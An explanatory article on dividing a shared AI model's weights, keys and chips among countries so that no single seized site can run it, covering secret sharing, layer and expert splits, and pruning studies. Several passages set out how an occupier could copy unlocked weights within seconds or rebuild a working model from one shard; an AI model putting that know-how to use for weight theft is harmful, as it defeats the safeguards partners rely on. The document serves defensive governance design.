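# Splitting an AI model's weights and compute across countries so that no single site can run it

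## What the proposal is and who has made it

Splitting a model across countries is a proposed safeguard for governments that own a powerful AI system together. The partners would put different parts of the system in different countries, so a government that seized the machines on its own territory would get only a fragment. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied a version of the idea in 2018 without assuming any particular kind of owner. In 2026 it reappeared in two political proposals: an outline of a treaty between nine democracies, and a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

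A large model runs on thousands of specialized chips, and the data centers that house them have to be in some country. Suppose nine governments pay for a model and one of them hosts it. The other eight have a treaty, seats on a board and perhaps some engineers on site, but the host has police and an army. If its government decides to break the treaty, it can send soldiers into the data center, expel the foreign engineers, copy the files and run the model alone. Moving the machines to another member only changes which government can do this, and putting a complete copy in every member country is worse, since any of the nine could then do it.

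The relevant unit is the site, meaning one or more data centers that one party could seize in a single action. Three buildings in one country are a single site if the same army can take all three on the same night.

### What there is to split

A language model is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers the calculation uses. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little, over an enormous quantity of text, until the output is good. This training is expensive, whereas the software around the weights is short and a government can buy chips. A government that has the weights and enough chips can run the model without further help from whoever trained it. It can also train the model further, for instance to remove restrictions the partners had agreed on.

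The calculation runs through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model and sometimes more than a hundred. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer below and passes a new list up. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Most of the work inside a layer is multiplication and addition. If the activations 2 and 3 arrive, and the layer's weights for one of its outputs are 0.5 and −1, then that output is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −2. The layer then usually applies some simple fixed rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A real layer does this with thousands of activations and a great many more weights. In symbols, layer *i* computes

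hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁, Wᵢ)

where hᵢ₋₁ stands for the activations that come in, Wᵢ for the layer's weights and hᵢ for the activations that go out. Each layer needs its own weights and the result of the layer before.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The program first cuts the text into tokens, each about the length of a short word, and turns every token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through all the model's layers, where the model combines them with what it has kept from earlier tokens. The model then gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. The program picks a token with a high score, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through all the layers, one after another, because each pass needs the token that the previous pass produced.

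The simplest way to split a model is between two layers. In an 80-layer model, for example, site A could hold layers 1 to 40 and site B layers 41 to 80. Site A runs its layers and sends the resulting activations, several thousand numbers for each token, by cable to site B. Site B runs the remaining layers, picks the next token and sends it back. Each site keeps its own shard, a piece of the model's actual weights, and the weights never travel between sites. Soldiers who seized site A would have the machines that turn text into activations, but not the layers needed to turn those activations into an answer.

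### Consent to every pass

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether two or more parties could train a model together so that each has to consent to every forward pass, which is inference, and every backward pass, the step in training that works out how the weights should change. They called this shared model governance, and the survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* puts model splitting under the same heading. Martic and colleagues were concerned about theft, because a model that trains for months or years accumulates a lot of value. Their DeepMind paper did not deal with war or treaties.

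Their method, model splitting, gives each party its own subset of the weights, with no overlap. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. In each training step, Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the resulting activations to Bob. Bob runs them through the rest of the model and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. He then works backward through his layers to find which changes would lower the loss, and sends Alice the gradients she needs to do the same for hers.

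Bob refuses consent by leaving his computers idle, which leaves Alice with activations she can't process any further. The scheme doesn't check signatures or passwords. The same is true of ordinary use after training. If there are more than two parties and each holds a shard that nobody else has, any one of them can stop the model from running, either deliberately or by accident.

Cryptographers already had two stronger tools for the purpose. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and several parties can share the key. Secure multiparty computation splits each number into shares, which are random-looking numbers that individually reveal nothing. Each party calculates on its own shares, and the parties combine their results at the end. Martic and colleagues ruled out both tools for training large neural networks because of the computation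 and communication required. They cited more than 1,000 times the computation for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multiparty computation, which also needed more than 16 bytes of communication for every multiplication of two-byte numbers.

Model splitting takes far less computation because each party works on its own weights unencrypted. This also weakens the protection, since a party that holds real weights can try to train replacements for the ones it lacks. Martic and colleagues called this model completion, and splitting is at most as secure as model completion is difficult. They assumed a strong attacker with everything except the missing weights, including the training data. After experiments on image classifiers and game-playing programs, they cautiously concluded that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive. A frontier model that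 several governments pay for would at least meet that condition.

### A partner that breaks the treaty

A model could be split between two companies or, as in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, between governments. The note, published in January 2026 by the research organization Forethought, describes a joint project to build AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project is patterned on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments set up in 1964. The note is tentative throughout, and its author expects to be wrong about most of the specifics.

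Nine countries would be founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the supply of advanced chips depends on them, which gives them bargaining power. The US would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could take them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions would include the aims that the developers train into the model, its deployment and any release of its weights.

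Half of the project's computing power would be in the US, partly because electricity is cheaper there and partly because the US would otherwise be less likely to join. Forethought warns that the US might take full control of the data centers once the project has created AGI. Voting rules could not stop a government that chose to ignore them, but the plan also has two physical safeguards. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The project would also, "if technically feasible," encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

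The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, has footnotes on splitting both the weights and the compute. For the weights, it suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret into shares so that a set number of them can recover it but any fewer reveal nothing about it. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, any six could unlock the model, so any four could block access by withholding their shares.

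Under the plan's voting rules, the US can block any major decision, because all the other members combined have only 48 percent of the votes. But the lock would let six of the other eight founders decrypt the weights without the US. An American negotiator would notice this inconsistency and probably ask for a scheme in which the weights can't be decrypted without the American part.

A bigger weakness appears after the vote, when the project has to decrypt the model to use it. Unless the project adds some further arrangement, the complete weights then sit in working data centers, half of them in the US. A host that waits for the others to unlock the model before sending in soldiers gets all the weights. The encrypted parts protect a model in storage, but Alice and Bob's arrangement also protects it in use, because neither of them ever holds the other's layers.

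Forethought has doubts about the kill switches, since the US might plausibly refuse to accept them. In a footnote, it suggests a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its share if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. Destroying those chips would shrink the project but wouldn't stop the defector's chips from running.

Others have proposed off switches that don't involve splitting the weights. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Plan A, in which data center chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the US halt their work at any time. Such a switch works only if the command reaches chips that the other side physically controls, and an occupier has good reason to cut the connection or tamper with the chips. If the switch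 fails, the occupier has a complete model, whereas splitting the weights keeps part of the model out of the building without relying on a command.

Forethought argues that the US might sign up because the terms leave it in control of the vast majority of decisions, while its partners share the cost and secure its supply of chips. The partners could also make threats, such as withholding the lithography machines needed to manufacture advanced chips. These arguments better support the US joining the project as a whole than accepting the clauses meant to restrain it. The draft treaty in the note's appendix splits computing power equally and has no clause on kill switches or encrypted weights. The author has since become more hesitant about the whole project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

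### One organization with the full set

Buterin came to the idea through a dispute about AI companies. Campaigners had urged employees who think frontier AI could end the world to resign and publicly explain why, a strategy called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness." Alexander wrote a post against it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause and objects to those who campaign mainly or only for SURA. He also wanted to keep room for a fallback, Plan C.

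Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Plan C as he understands it. In this plan, the AI companies that take safety seriously race to widen their lead. When AI is close to becoming dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

Buterin grants that Plan C makes sense to those pursuing it, but objects that every competitor can reason the same way. He applies a principle he learned from Alexander's own older essays, that we should treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because it amounts to "we are the good guys, so we should get there first," which openly nationalist advocates of an AI race also believe. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global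 Power in Few Hands* (2026) gives the practical side of the argument: if several laboratories adopt Plan C, each may come to see the others' speed as a threat, and pressure to keep the lead rewards secrecy.

One of Vitalik Buterin's alternatives, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), is a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights across jurisdictions, making it harder for one organization to control the complete set. As reported, the suggestion doesn't specify how many jurisdictions would be involved or how many of them must cooperate to run the model. It is part of a wider program of public access to models, widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Public access and splitting cannot apply to the same model, because dividing the weights protects nothing if anyone can download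 them.

Buterin's worry is also broader than Forethought's. Forethought wants to restrain a government, above all the American one, while Buterin wants no single organization to have the whole model, whether it is a government or a company. This affects the design, because if one company runs shards in five countries, a raid by any one government captures only a fragment, but the company still controls everything. To restrain the company as well, the shards need different operators who can each refuse to run their part.

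### What a split model has to achieve

Whichever of these dangers the partners have in mind, anyone who seizes a site must be unable to get a working system from it, both at the time and for some time afterwards. The occupier keeps the shard and may have chips, good engineers and much of the original training data to rebuild the rest of the model. Martic and colleagues assumed a similar attacker.

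The split system must also stay usable in peacetime. The model can't start on a token until data for the previous one has crossed at least one border, and a power cut in one country can stop the model in all of them. If the service becomes too slow or too fragile, the partners will be tempted to keep a complete copy somewhere, and whoever hosts that copy can seize the whole model.

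## Splitting keys, stored weights, running weights and chips

"Splitting the model" can mean four things. The partners can divide the key that decrypts the weights, the stored file of weights, the weights in the chips' memory while the model runs, or the chips themselves. What soldiers capture when they seize a site depends on which of these the partners divide and whether the model is idle or running at the time. An idle model is a file on disks, while a running model is in the memory of working chips, ready to generate the next token.

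| What the partners divide | Seizure while the model is idle | Seizure while the model is running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decryption key | Encrypted weights and one share of the key, useless without more shares | The complete weights |
| The stored file, as secret shares | One share of every weight, which reveals nothing | The complete weights |
| The running weights | One shard of real weights | The same shard |
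| The chips only | The complete weights, if the site stores them | The complete weights |

The table assumes that the occupier takes one site, and that this site is one of those that run the model.

### Hiding a weight in two numbers

Encryption turns a file into what looks like random data, and a short key, typically 32 bytes long, turns it back. The partners then have to guard the key, which is much smaller than the file. Encrypting the key would only create another key to guard. A single accident can destroy the key if they keep it in one safe, but every extra copy gives a thief another place to try. Shamir (1979) described this problem in *How to Share a Secret* and solved it by dividing the secret into shares.

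The simplest kind of secret sharing needs only addition. For example, a weight of 37 can be split between two sites using arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of any result. A computer picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and gives it to site A. Site B gets 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, and the last two digits are 37.

Suppose an occupier takes site A and finds the 82. Site B would have 18 if the weight were 0, 19 if it were 1, and 17 if it were 99. Each possible weight matches exactly one number at site B, and since the computer chose 82 at random, all 100 weights remain equally likely. Someone who found only the 55 at site B would learn nothing about the weight either. A faster computer would not help, because neither share alone contains any information about the weight. Encryption gives a slightly weaker guarantee, because a search through all possible keys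 would eventually find the right one, although no foreseeable computer could finish the search.

The computer has to draw a new random number for each weight. If it used 82 for all of them, site B's file would be the real model with every weight shifted by the same amount, and an occupier could recover the model by trying all 100 shifts.

The method also works with more sites. With three, the computer picks two random numbers and calculates a third so that all three add up to the weight. But all three sites then have to contribute, and if a fire destroys one site's file, the partners lose the model for good.

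### Any six of nine

Shamir's paper starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. For every group of five, there must be at least one lock that none of them can open, and there are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven. The nine founders in Forethought's treaty, with a six-of-nine rule, would need 126 locks, and each founder would carry 56 keys.

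Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. In the simplest case, any two of three sites can recover the secret, and the curve is a straight line. The line's height at x = 0 is the secret, and its slope is random. For a weight of 37 and a slope of 45, the line is 37 + 45x. This time the arithmetic is modulo 101, so the computer subtracts 101 whenever a result exceeds 100. Site 1 receives the height at x = 1, which is 82. Site 2 receives 26 (127 minus 101), and site 3 receives 71 (172 minus 101).

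Any two sites can combine their points to find the line. For example, the height changes by 26 − 82 = −56 from site 1 to site 2, which is the same as 45 modulo 101. Going back one step from site 1 therefore gives the weight, 82 − 45 = 37. A single site has only one point, and lines through that point lead to every possible weight, so it can't tell which weight is correct.

The modulus has to be a prime number because finding the line can involve division. Modulo 100, sites 1 and 3 would hold the shares 82 and 72, which fit a weight of 37 or 87 equally well.

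For a threshold of *k* sites, the line becomes a polynomial of degree *k* − 1:

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (modulo a prime)

Here a₀ is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and site *i* receives q(i). Any *k* points determine the polynomial. With *k* − 1 points, every value of a₀ is still possible and equally likely. A rule that requires six of nine sites needs a polynomial of degree five.

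A share is no larger than the secret it comes from. A model with 2 trillion one-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB), so nine shares take up 18 TB, which fits on one large hard disk. Governments can therefore protect stored weights perfectly at almost no cost. Shamir thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests," and the founders of an international AI project would be in a similar position.

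### Dividing the key or dividing the file

Forethought doesn't specify whether the founders' parts come from the key or the file, and Shamir's method works for either. A participant in the discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* wrote about a third option, distributing "encrypted chunks of the weights." If each chunk is a ninth of the encrypted file, the project needs all nine to get a complete model, instead of six.

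Dividing the key is more convenient than dividing the file, because every data center can keep the whole encrypted file and the founders can unlock it by sending a few bytes each. But anyone who secretly keeps the rebuilt key can decrypt every copy of that file from then on. If the founders divide the file itself, no such key exists, but they have to send several shares of 2 TB each to the site that will run the model, which takes only minutes on a fast connection. Either way, that site ends up with the complete, unencrypted weights.

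### The day after the vote

Shamir illustrated threshold schemes with a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a card with a share of the signature key. A machine accepts any three cards, makes a temporary copy of the key, signs the check and destroys the copy. Between checks the machine contains nothing secret, so the company doesn't have to guard it.

A language model needs its secret, the weights, for much longer. To multiply an activation by a weight of 0.5, a chip ordinarily needs the 0.5 itself, because an encrypted version would give a meaningless result. Unless the sites calculate directly on the shares, which is far slower, the weights must be readable during every pass through the layers. A busy service runs these passes day and night, so its readable copy of the weights lasts as long as the service does, perhaps for months.

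Suppose that on Monday six of Forethought's nine founders agree to deploy the model. They send their shares of the key to the project's data centers, whose computers rebuild the key, decrypt the weights and load them into the chips. If, on Sunday, the American government had seized the data centers it hosts, it would have had the encrypted weights but only one of the six key shares needed to decrypt them. If it seizes the data centers on Tuesday instead, it gets the complete weights in readable form. The other founders can then withdraw their consent and encrypt the stored file again with a new key, but the host will still have the readable copy in its chips.

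Once the vote unlocks the model, any other founder whose data centers run it could also take all of it. The lock is designed mainly to restrain the US, but opening it gives several governments the same opportunity.

The remaining safeguard is the kill switches, which would have to work very quickly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the standard speed of connections in modern data centers as more than 400 gigabits per second. At 400 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes 40 seconds to copy. A host that plans ahead could have a few trusted engineers copy the weights before any soldiers move. Even if the other founders then destroyed every chip in the building, the host could run its copy on chips somewhere else. The partners could agree to erase the readable weights at regular intervals, but they have no good way to check that nobody kept a copy.

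A divided key still protects backups, retired models and new models that the founders haven't yet agreed to deploy. It protects a new model only if the site that trained it has deleted its own copy, because ordinary training also needs readable weights.

A secure enclave might narrow the gap. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that decrypts data internally and is meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used an enclave to evaluate Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The two sides first approved the code, using hardware attestation to confirm what would run. The weights and test questions then entered the enclave encrypted, and both stayed confidential during the evaluation. Founders could likewise send their shares only to an enclave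 whose code they had approved.

In that test, however, Google owned both the enclave and the model, so it had no reason to steal the weights, and they needed protection only from the evaluators. The founders would be trusting the chips' defenses against an occupying government. That government could take the chips to a laboratory and spend months trying to open them, and it would need to succeed only once. It could also use the model without extracting the weights, unless the enclave needed regular permission from abroad to keep working.

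### Keeping the running weights apart

In Martic and colleagues' arrangement, Alice and Bob never assemble the weights, so a government that seized Alice's site would capture the same shard whether it acted before or after the vote.

When a model is idle, secret shares protect its weights better than plain shards do. An occupier who seizes a site storing half of the layers gets half of the model's real weights and can use them as a starting point for training the rest. If the site instead stores one secret share of every weight, the occupier gets a file as large as the whole model but can learn nothing from it.

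The partners can combine the two methods. They cut the model into shards, encrypt each shard at its own site, and divide the keys among the founders under the six-out-of-nine rule. While the model is idle, anyone who seizes a site gets only an encrypted shard. After the vote, each site decrypts only its own shard, so anyone who seizes a site gets one readable shard. This would fix the largest weakness in Forethought's design, but it would require sending data across borders for every token. Backups must be split between the sites in the same way, because a site that runs layers 1 to 40 and stores a spare copy of layers 41 to 80 has the whole model.

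### How few chips one copy needs

Dividing the chips is the easiest of the four to negotiate, since governments are used to dividing equipment. It also limits what each country can do with the model, but a country that has the weights needs very few chips to run the model.

The chips must have enough memory between them to hold the weights, here 2,000 gigabytes (GB). TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* lists 192 GB for each AI chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems and 288 GB in the later GB300. Nvidia also lists 288 GB for each chip in its newest system, Vera Rubin. The weights therefore fit on eleven 192 GB chips or seven 288 GB chips. Seven would leave only 16 GB for the activations and for what the model keeps from earlier tokens, so an engineer would probably use eight. Storing each weight in two bytes would roughly double the number of chips needed, while using half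 a byte would roughly halve it, with some loss of quality.

These chips are common. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the B300, the chip in the GB300 systems, already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue. One Vera Rubin rack, a cabinet of 72 chips, has 20.7 TB of this memory, enough to hold ten copies of the weights.

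Eight chips would also run the model at a useful speed. By NVIDIA's figures, each Vera Rubin chip can read 19.2 TB per second from its memory, so eight can read all 2 TB of weights in about 13 milliseconds. If the model uses every weight for every token, it can produce up to about 75 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone can read. Each pass over the weights can also serve many users at once. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 chips in 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so eight chips would need about 20 kilowatts.

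Data centers are far larger than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them from satellite images and permits, estimates that the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts. Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. Because this unit measures speed, working out how many copies of the model fit in a site's memory takes some guesswork. If each chip has only 192 GB of memory but is ten times as fast as an H100, one copy takes eleven chips, or 110 H100-equivalents. These assumptions are chosen to keep the estimated number of copies low.

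The table below applies this estimate to Epoch AI's figures for the three largest sites and a much smaller one at Sines in Portugal. It also includes Huawei's center at Horinger, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger's capacity at roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Copies of the model, low estimate |
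| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, US | 1,475,000 | 13,400 |
| Stargate Abilene, US | 1,019,000 | 9,300 |
| New Carlisle, US | 818,000 | 7,400 |
| Horinger, China | about 103,000 | 900 |
| Sines, Portugal (April 2026) | 32,000 | 290 |

If nine countries divided the capacity of Colossus 2 equally, each would have about 164,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 1,500 copies by the same estimate. That is more than the world's largest data center had at the end of 2024. The largest data center's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a share that looks small when the partners sign a treaty may soon be large.

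To stop a captor from running even one copy, the partners would have to leave each site with less memory than the model needs, which here means no more than six of the larger chips. Limits on computing speed don't achieve this. Rahman considers the strictest limit in the literature, a proposal to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and shows that a developer could stay under it with 50 older A100 chips of 80 GB each. Together these have 4 TB of memory, twice what the weights require. Rahman is concerned with secret training, and recommends limits on memory as well as speed. A project that wants to serve nine countries couldn't work with six-chip sites anyway.

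Dividing the chips does limit how many copies of the model a captor can run. That matters a good deal if each copy can do the work of a skilled employee, because even 1,500 copies would amount to a large organization, and 13,400 would be a much larger one. Dividing the chips also slows down a captor who has only a shard of the weights and must train the rest, because training takes far more computing power than running a single copy.

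## Cutting a model by layers, by slices of each layer, or by experts

A large model doesn't fit on a single chip, so engineers routinely cut models into pieces. They give each chip a run of consecutive layers, a slice of every layer or, in some models, a few of the specialist blocks known as experts. Governments could divide a running model's weights between countries in the same ways. The pieces would still have to work well together, but each would also have to be useless on its own, which engineers don't require when they split a model across chips.

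Suppose nine countries share an 80-layer model. Between layers, each token is a list of 8,000 two-byte activations, or 16 kilobytes (KB).

### Whole layers

Splitting a model between layers is called pipeline parallelism. Each site holds a pipeline stage, which here is a run of eight or nine consecutive layers. With nine stages, eight lists of activations cross a border for each token, 128 KB in total, plus the chosen token, which returns to the first site. The data each layer saves from earlier tokens stays at its site because no other layer needs it.

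Systems of this kind already run over ordinary networks. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) studies PETALS, in which servers in different places each hold consecutive blocks of layers, and the user's computer carries the activations from one server to the next. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, split a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, between two PCs. With a single user, each PC would sit idle while the other worked, so the researchers interleaved requests from two users. The pair of PCs produced 1.79 times as much text as the unsplit model did for one user.

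None of the nine sites could answer a question as it stands. Someone who seized the first site couldn't turn its activations into an answer, and a middle site receives and produces only activations. The last site can turn activations into words, but only after they have been through the 71 or so layers before it. The first site does receive all the text, both questions and answers, because every new token is sent back to it, so its host could read the other partners' conversations without seizing anything.

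### A slice of every layer

Tensor parallelism cuts through the layers instead of between them, so each site holds part of every weight matrix. For example, a layer might calculate 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −2. If site A holds the weight 0.5 and site B holds −1, A gets 1 and B gets −3, and the sites have to add these to get the layer's output. They can't wait until the end of the model to do this, because the layer may apply a further step to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The correct result is then 0, but if each site applied that step before adding, they would have 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

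*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) describes how engineers avoid some of the additions by treating matrices in pairs. They cut the first matrix of a pair by its outputs, so each site gets finished values for its own part and can apply the fixed rule immediately. They cut the second by its inputs, and only those results need adding up. Each layer of a language model has two blocks that are cut this way: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. A model with L layers therefore needs 2L additions per token, the total given in *Parallel Track Transformers* (2026), so an 80-layer model needs 160.

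For each addition, eight sites could send their partial results to the ninth and get the total back, which takes 16 transfers. One token would then need 2,560 transfers and about 41 megabytes (MB), or 320 times as much data as a cut by layers. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes how running the attention and feed-forward blocks side by side can halve the number of additions. But the model has to be built that way, and the sites would still have to stop and add up their results 80 times per token.

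Tensor parallelism, which cuts each layer into slices, is practical inside a data center because the links there are very fast. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes it as much less efficient between machines without such links, and *FlexPipe* (2025) calls it impractical over ordinary networks. Between countries, the network delay alone would probably rule it out.

The security of slices is less certain. An occupier gets some of the weights from every matrix. Martic and colleagues expected missing slices to be easy to restore, though they tested only missing layers. They pointed to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They also cited the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a trained network needs only a small part of itself, spread over all its layers.

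Neither argument applies well to a nine-way cut. Dropout usually switches off at most half of a layer, while this occupier lacks eight-ninths of each layer, and many large language models are trained without dropout. The lottery ticket helps an occupier only if the seized site holds it, and the partners could scatter the weights so that no site does. The worry is more serious with two sites. The closest evidence comes from experiments that remove experts, which also leave part of every layer in place.

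### A few experts from every layer

In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller blocks, the experts, replace the single feed-forward block of a layer. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks a few of them. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores:

output = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's activations, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is its weighting, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. In Kimi K2, a Chinese model, the router picks eight of the 384 experts in each layer, so a token uses only about 32 billion of the model's 1,026 billion weights (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025, *REAP the Experts*).

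*Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that each device normally holds a full copy of the attention weights and the router, plus its own experts. In every layer, a token's activations travel to the devices that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. The traffic depends on how many devices hold those experts, since experts on the same device can share one copy of the activations. If the partners placed the experts at random across nine countries, a token's eight chosen experts would be spread over about five foreign sites on average, besides any at home. Each layer would then need ten transfers, five out and five back, or 800 transfers and 13 MB per token if all 80 layers have experts.

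Shi and colleagues reduce the traffic by putting experts that the router often picks together on the same device. Partners in a split model would have a reason to separate such experts, because experts that work together are more useful to an occupier. *HybridEP* (2025) describes a method for several data centers that sends experts as well as activations over the network. That method would give sites weights that the split is meant to keep from them.

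The Kimi K2 figures imply that the copied parts, which are everything outside the 384 experts, total about 11 billion weights, or roughly 1 percent of the model. A site with these and a ninth of the experts would hold 12 percent of the weights, including everything needed to read a prompt and write an answer. Whoever occupied the site could restrict the router to those experts and run the smaller model immediately, without further training.

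### How well a model runs with experts missing

Companies want to save memory, so researchers have studied this closely. Lasby and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Cerebras, developed a method called REAP that gives each expert a score:

Sⱼ = the average of gⱼ(x) × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens sent to expert j

The term ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output, so the score measures how much the expert typically contributes when the router uses it. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores and doesn't retrain the rest. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) compared REAP with other ways of choosing which experts to delete, including choosing at random. The table gives the percentage of coding problems that each model solved with all its experts and with half of them. The problems were real software bugs to fix for the two larger models and short programs to write for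 the two smaller ones.

| Model | All experts | A well-chosen half | A badly chosen half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54 | 52 | 0 (those used most often) |
| Kimi K2 | 55 | 58 | 0 (those used most often) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89 | 90 | 27 (random) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 93 | 89 | 14 (random) |

The last column matters most for a split model, because the partners decide which experts go where. If they assigned experts at random, a site with half of them would have a model that programs poorly, and a site with a quarter would have nothing useful. Jha found that a random quarter of Qwen3.6's experts could not complete a one-line function, and a ninth would presumably do no better.

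A random selection does so badly partly because experts seldom match subjects such as chemistry or law. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that experts in standard models specialize in things like prepositions and punctuation, so almost any text needs most of them. The paper's own model, also called EMO, is trained to route all the tokens of a document to experts from the same limited pool, which leads groups of experts to specialize in subjects. Keeping only the best eighth of the experts for a subject lowered EMO's scores on knowledge tests by about 3 percentage points, and a standard model's by about 15. A country that received the mathematics experts of a model like EMO would therefore have a model that is good at mathematics. Partners who plan to cut by experts should avoid this kind of training, even though it helps save memory.

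Even a well-chosen half of the experts loses more ability than the coding scores suggest. Jha chose experts mainly for programming, and the halved model still programmed well but was much worse at predicting ordinary conversation. *OMP-MoE* (2026) likewise used mathematical text to choose half of a model's experts, and the model kept its score on school mathematics. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, used REAP on two models that perform everyday tasks for a web-hosting company. With half its experts, one model kept 99 percent of its score on tasks such as sorting products into categories, but only 70 percent on writing. The other kept 80 and 43 percent. Most of the damage to marketing emails was broken formatting or text that ran on without end, which an occupier might tolerate. Multiple-choice tests can miss much worse losses. In *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026),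 the model OLMoE kept more than 90 percent of its multiple-choice accuracy after losing a quarter of its experts, but could no longer solve any of the programming problems.

A four-way split would leave each site with a quarter of the experts. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) kept the best quarter of the experts in a 122-billion-weight model. The reduced model solved 71 of 120 programming problems, compared with 107 for the full model, and in 44 cases it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. On a fresh set of 130 problems, stopping each loop and trying again raised the number solved from 89 to 104, and an occupier could do the same with no extra data. Adding small trained corrections and restoring two experts per layer raised the number to 116, but Jha fitted those corrections to the outputs of the full model's experts, which an occupier wouldn't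 have. On another model, Laguna-S-2.1, the same repair reached only 57, compared with 119 for the full model.

Jha's earlier experiment used a repair that is easier for an occupier to copy. The full Qwen3.6 model answered about 1,900 prompts. Jha then trained the best quarter of the model on those answers for less than three hours on one desktop machine. This recovered about half of the lost score on one programming test and a quarter on another. An occupier could have saved such answers while the service was running normally.

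A cut by experts therefore clearly fails the requirement if there are two sites, or if one site gets the most useful experts. With nine sites and a random assignment, the captured model would probably be very weak at first, but it would still be complete, and the occupier could start improving it on the first day.

### One small piece that the rest can't do without

The pieces need not be equal. Alice could have only the first layer and Bob the rest. If the model has 2 TB of weights in 80 equal layers, Alice's piece is 25 GB and fits on one chip, so even a country without a large data center could hold it.

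For a mixture-of-experts model, the partners could instead keep the attention weights and the router at one site and send only experts to the others. In Kimi K2, that site would hold about 1 percent of the weights, and the other sites would hold experts but not the weights that compute their inputs. Activations would still have to travel to the other sites and back in every layer.

Some essential pieces are smaller still. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found a few experts that produce enormous activations that the attention blocks of later layers rely on. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has ten of them among 15,677 experts. Removing those ten cut its average score on five difficult tests from 76 to 2, while removing ten others at random made almost no difference. Qwen3-30B has three among 6,144, and removing them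 lowered its average on a range of easier tests from 70 to 55. Those three are in the model's first few layers, so a site that held those layers would also hold them.

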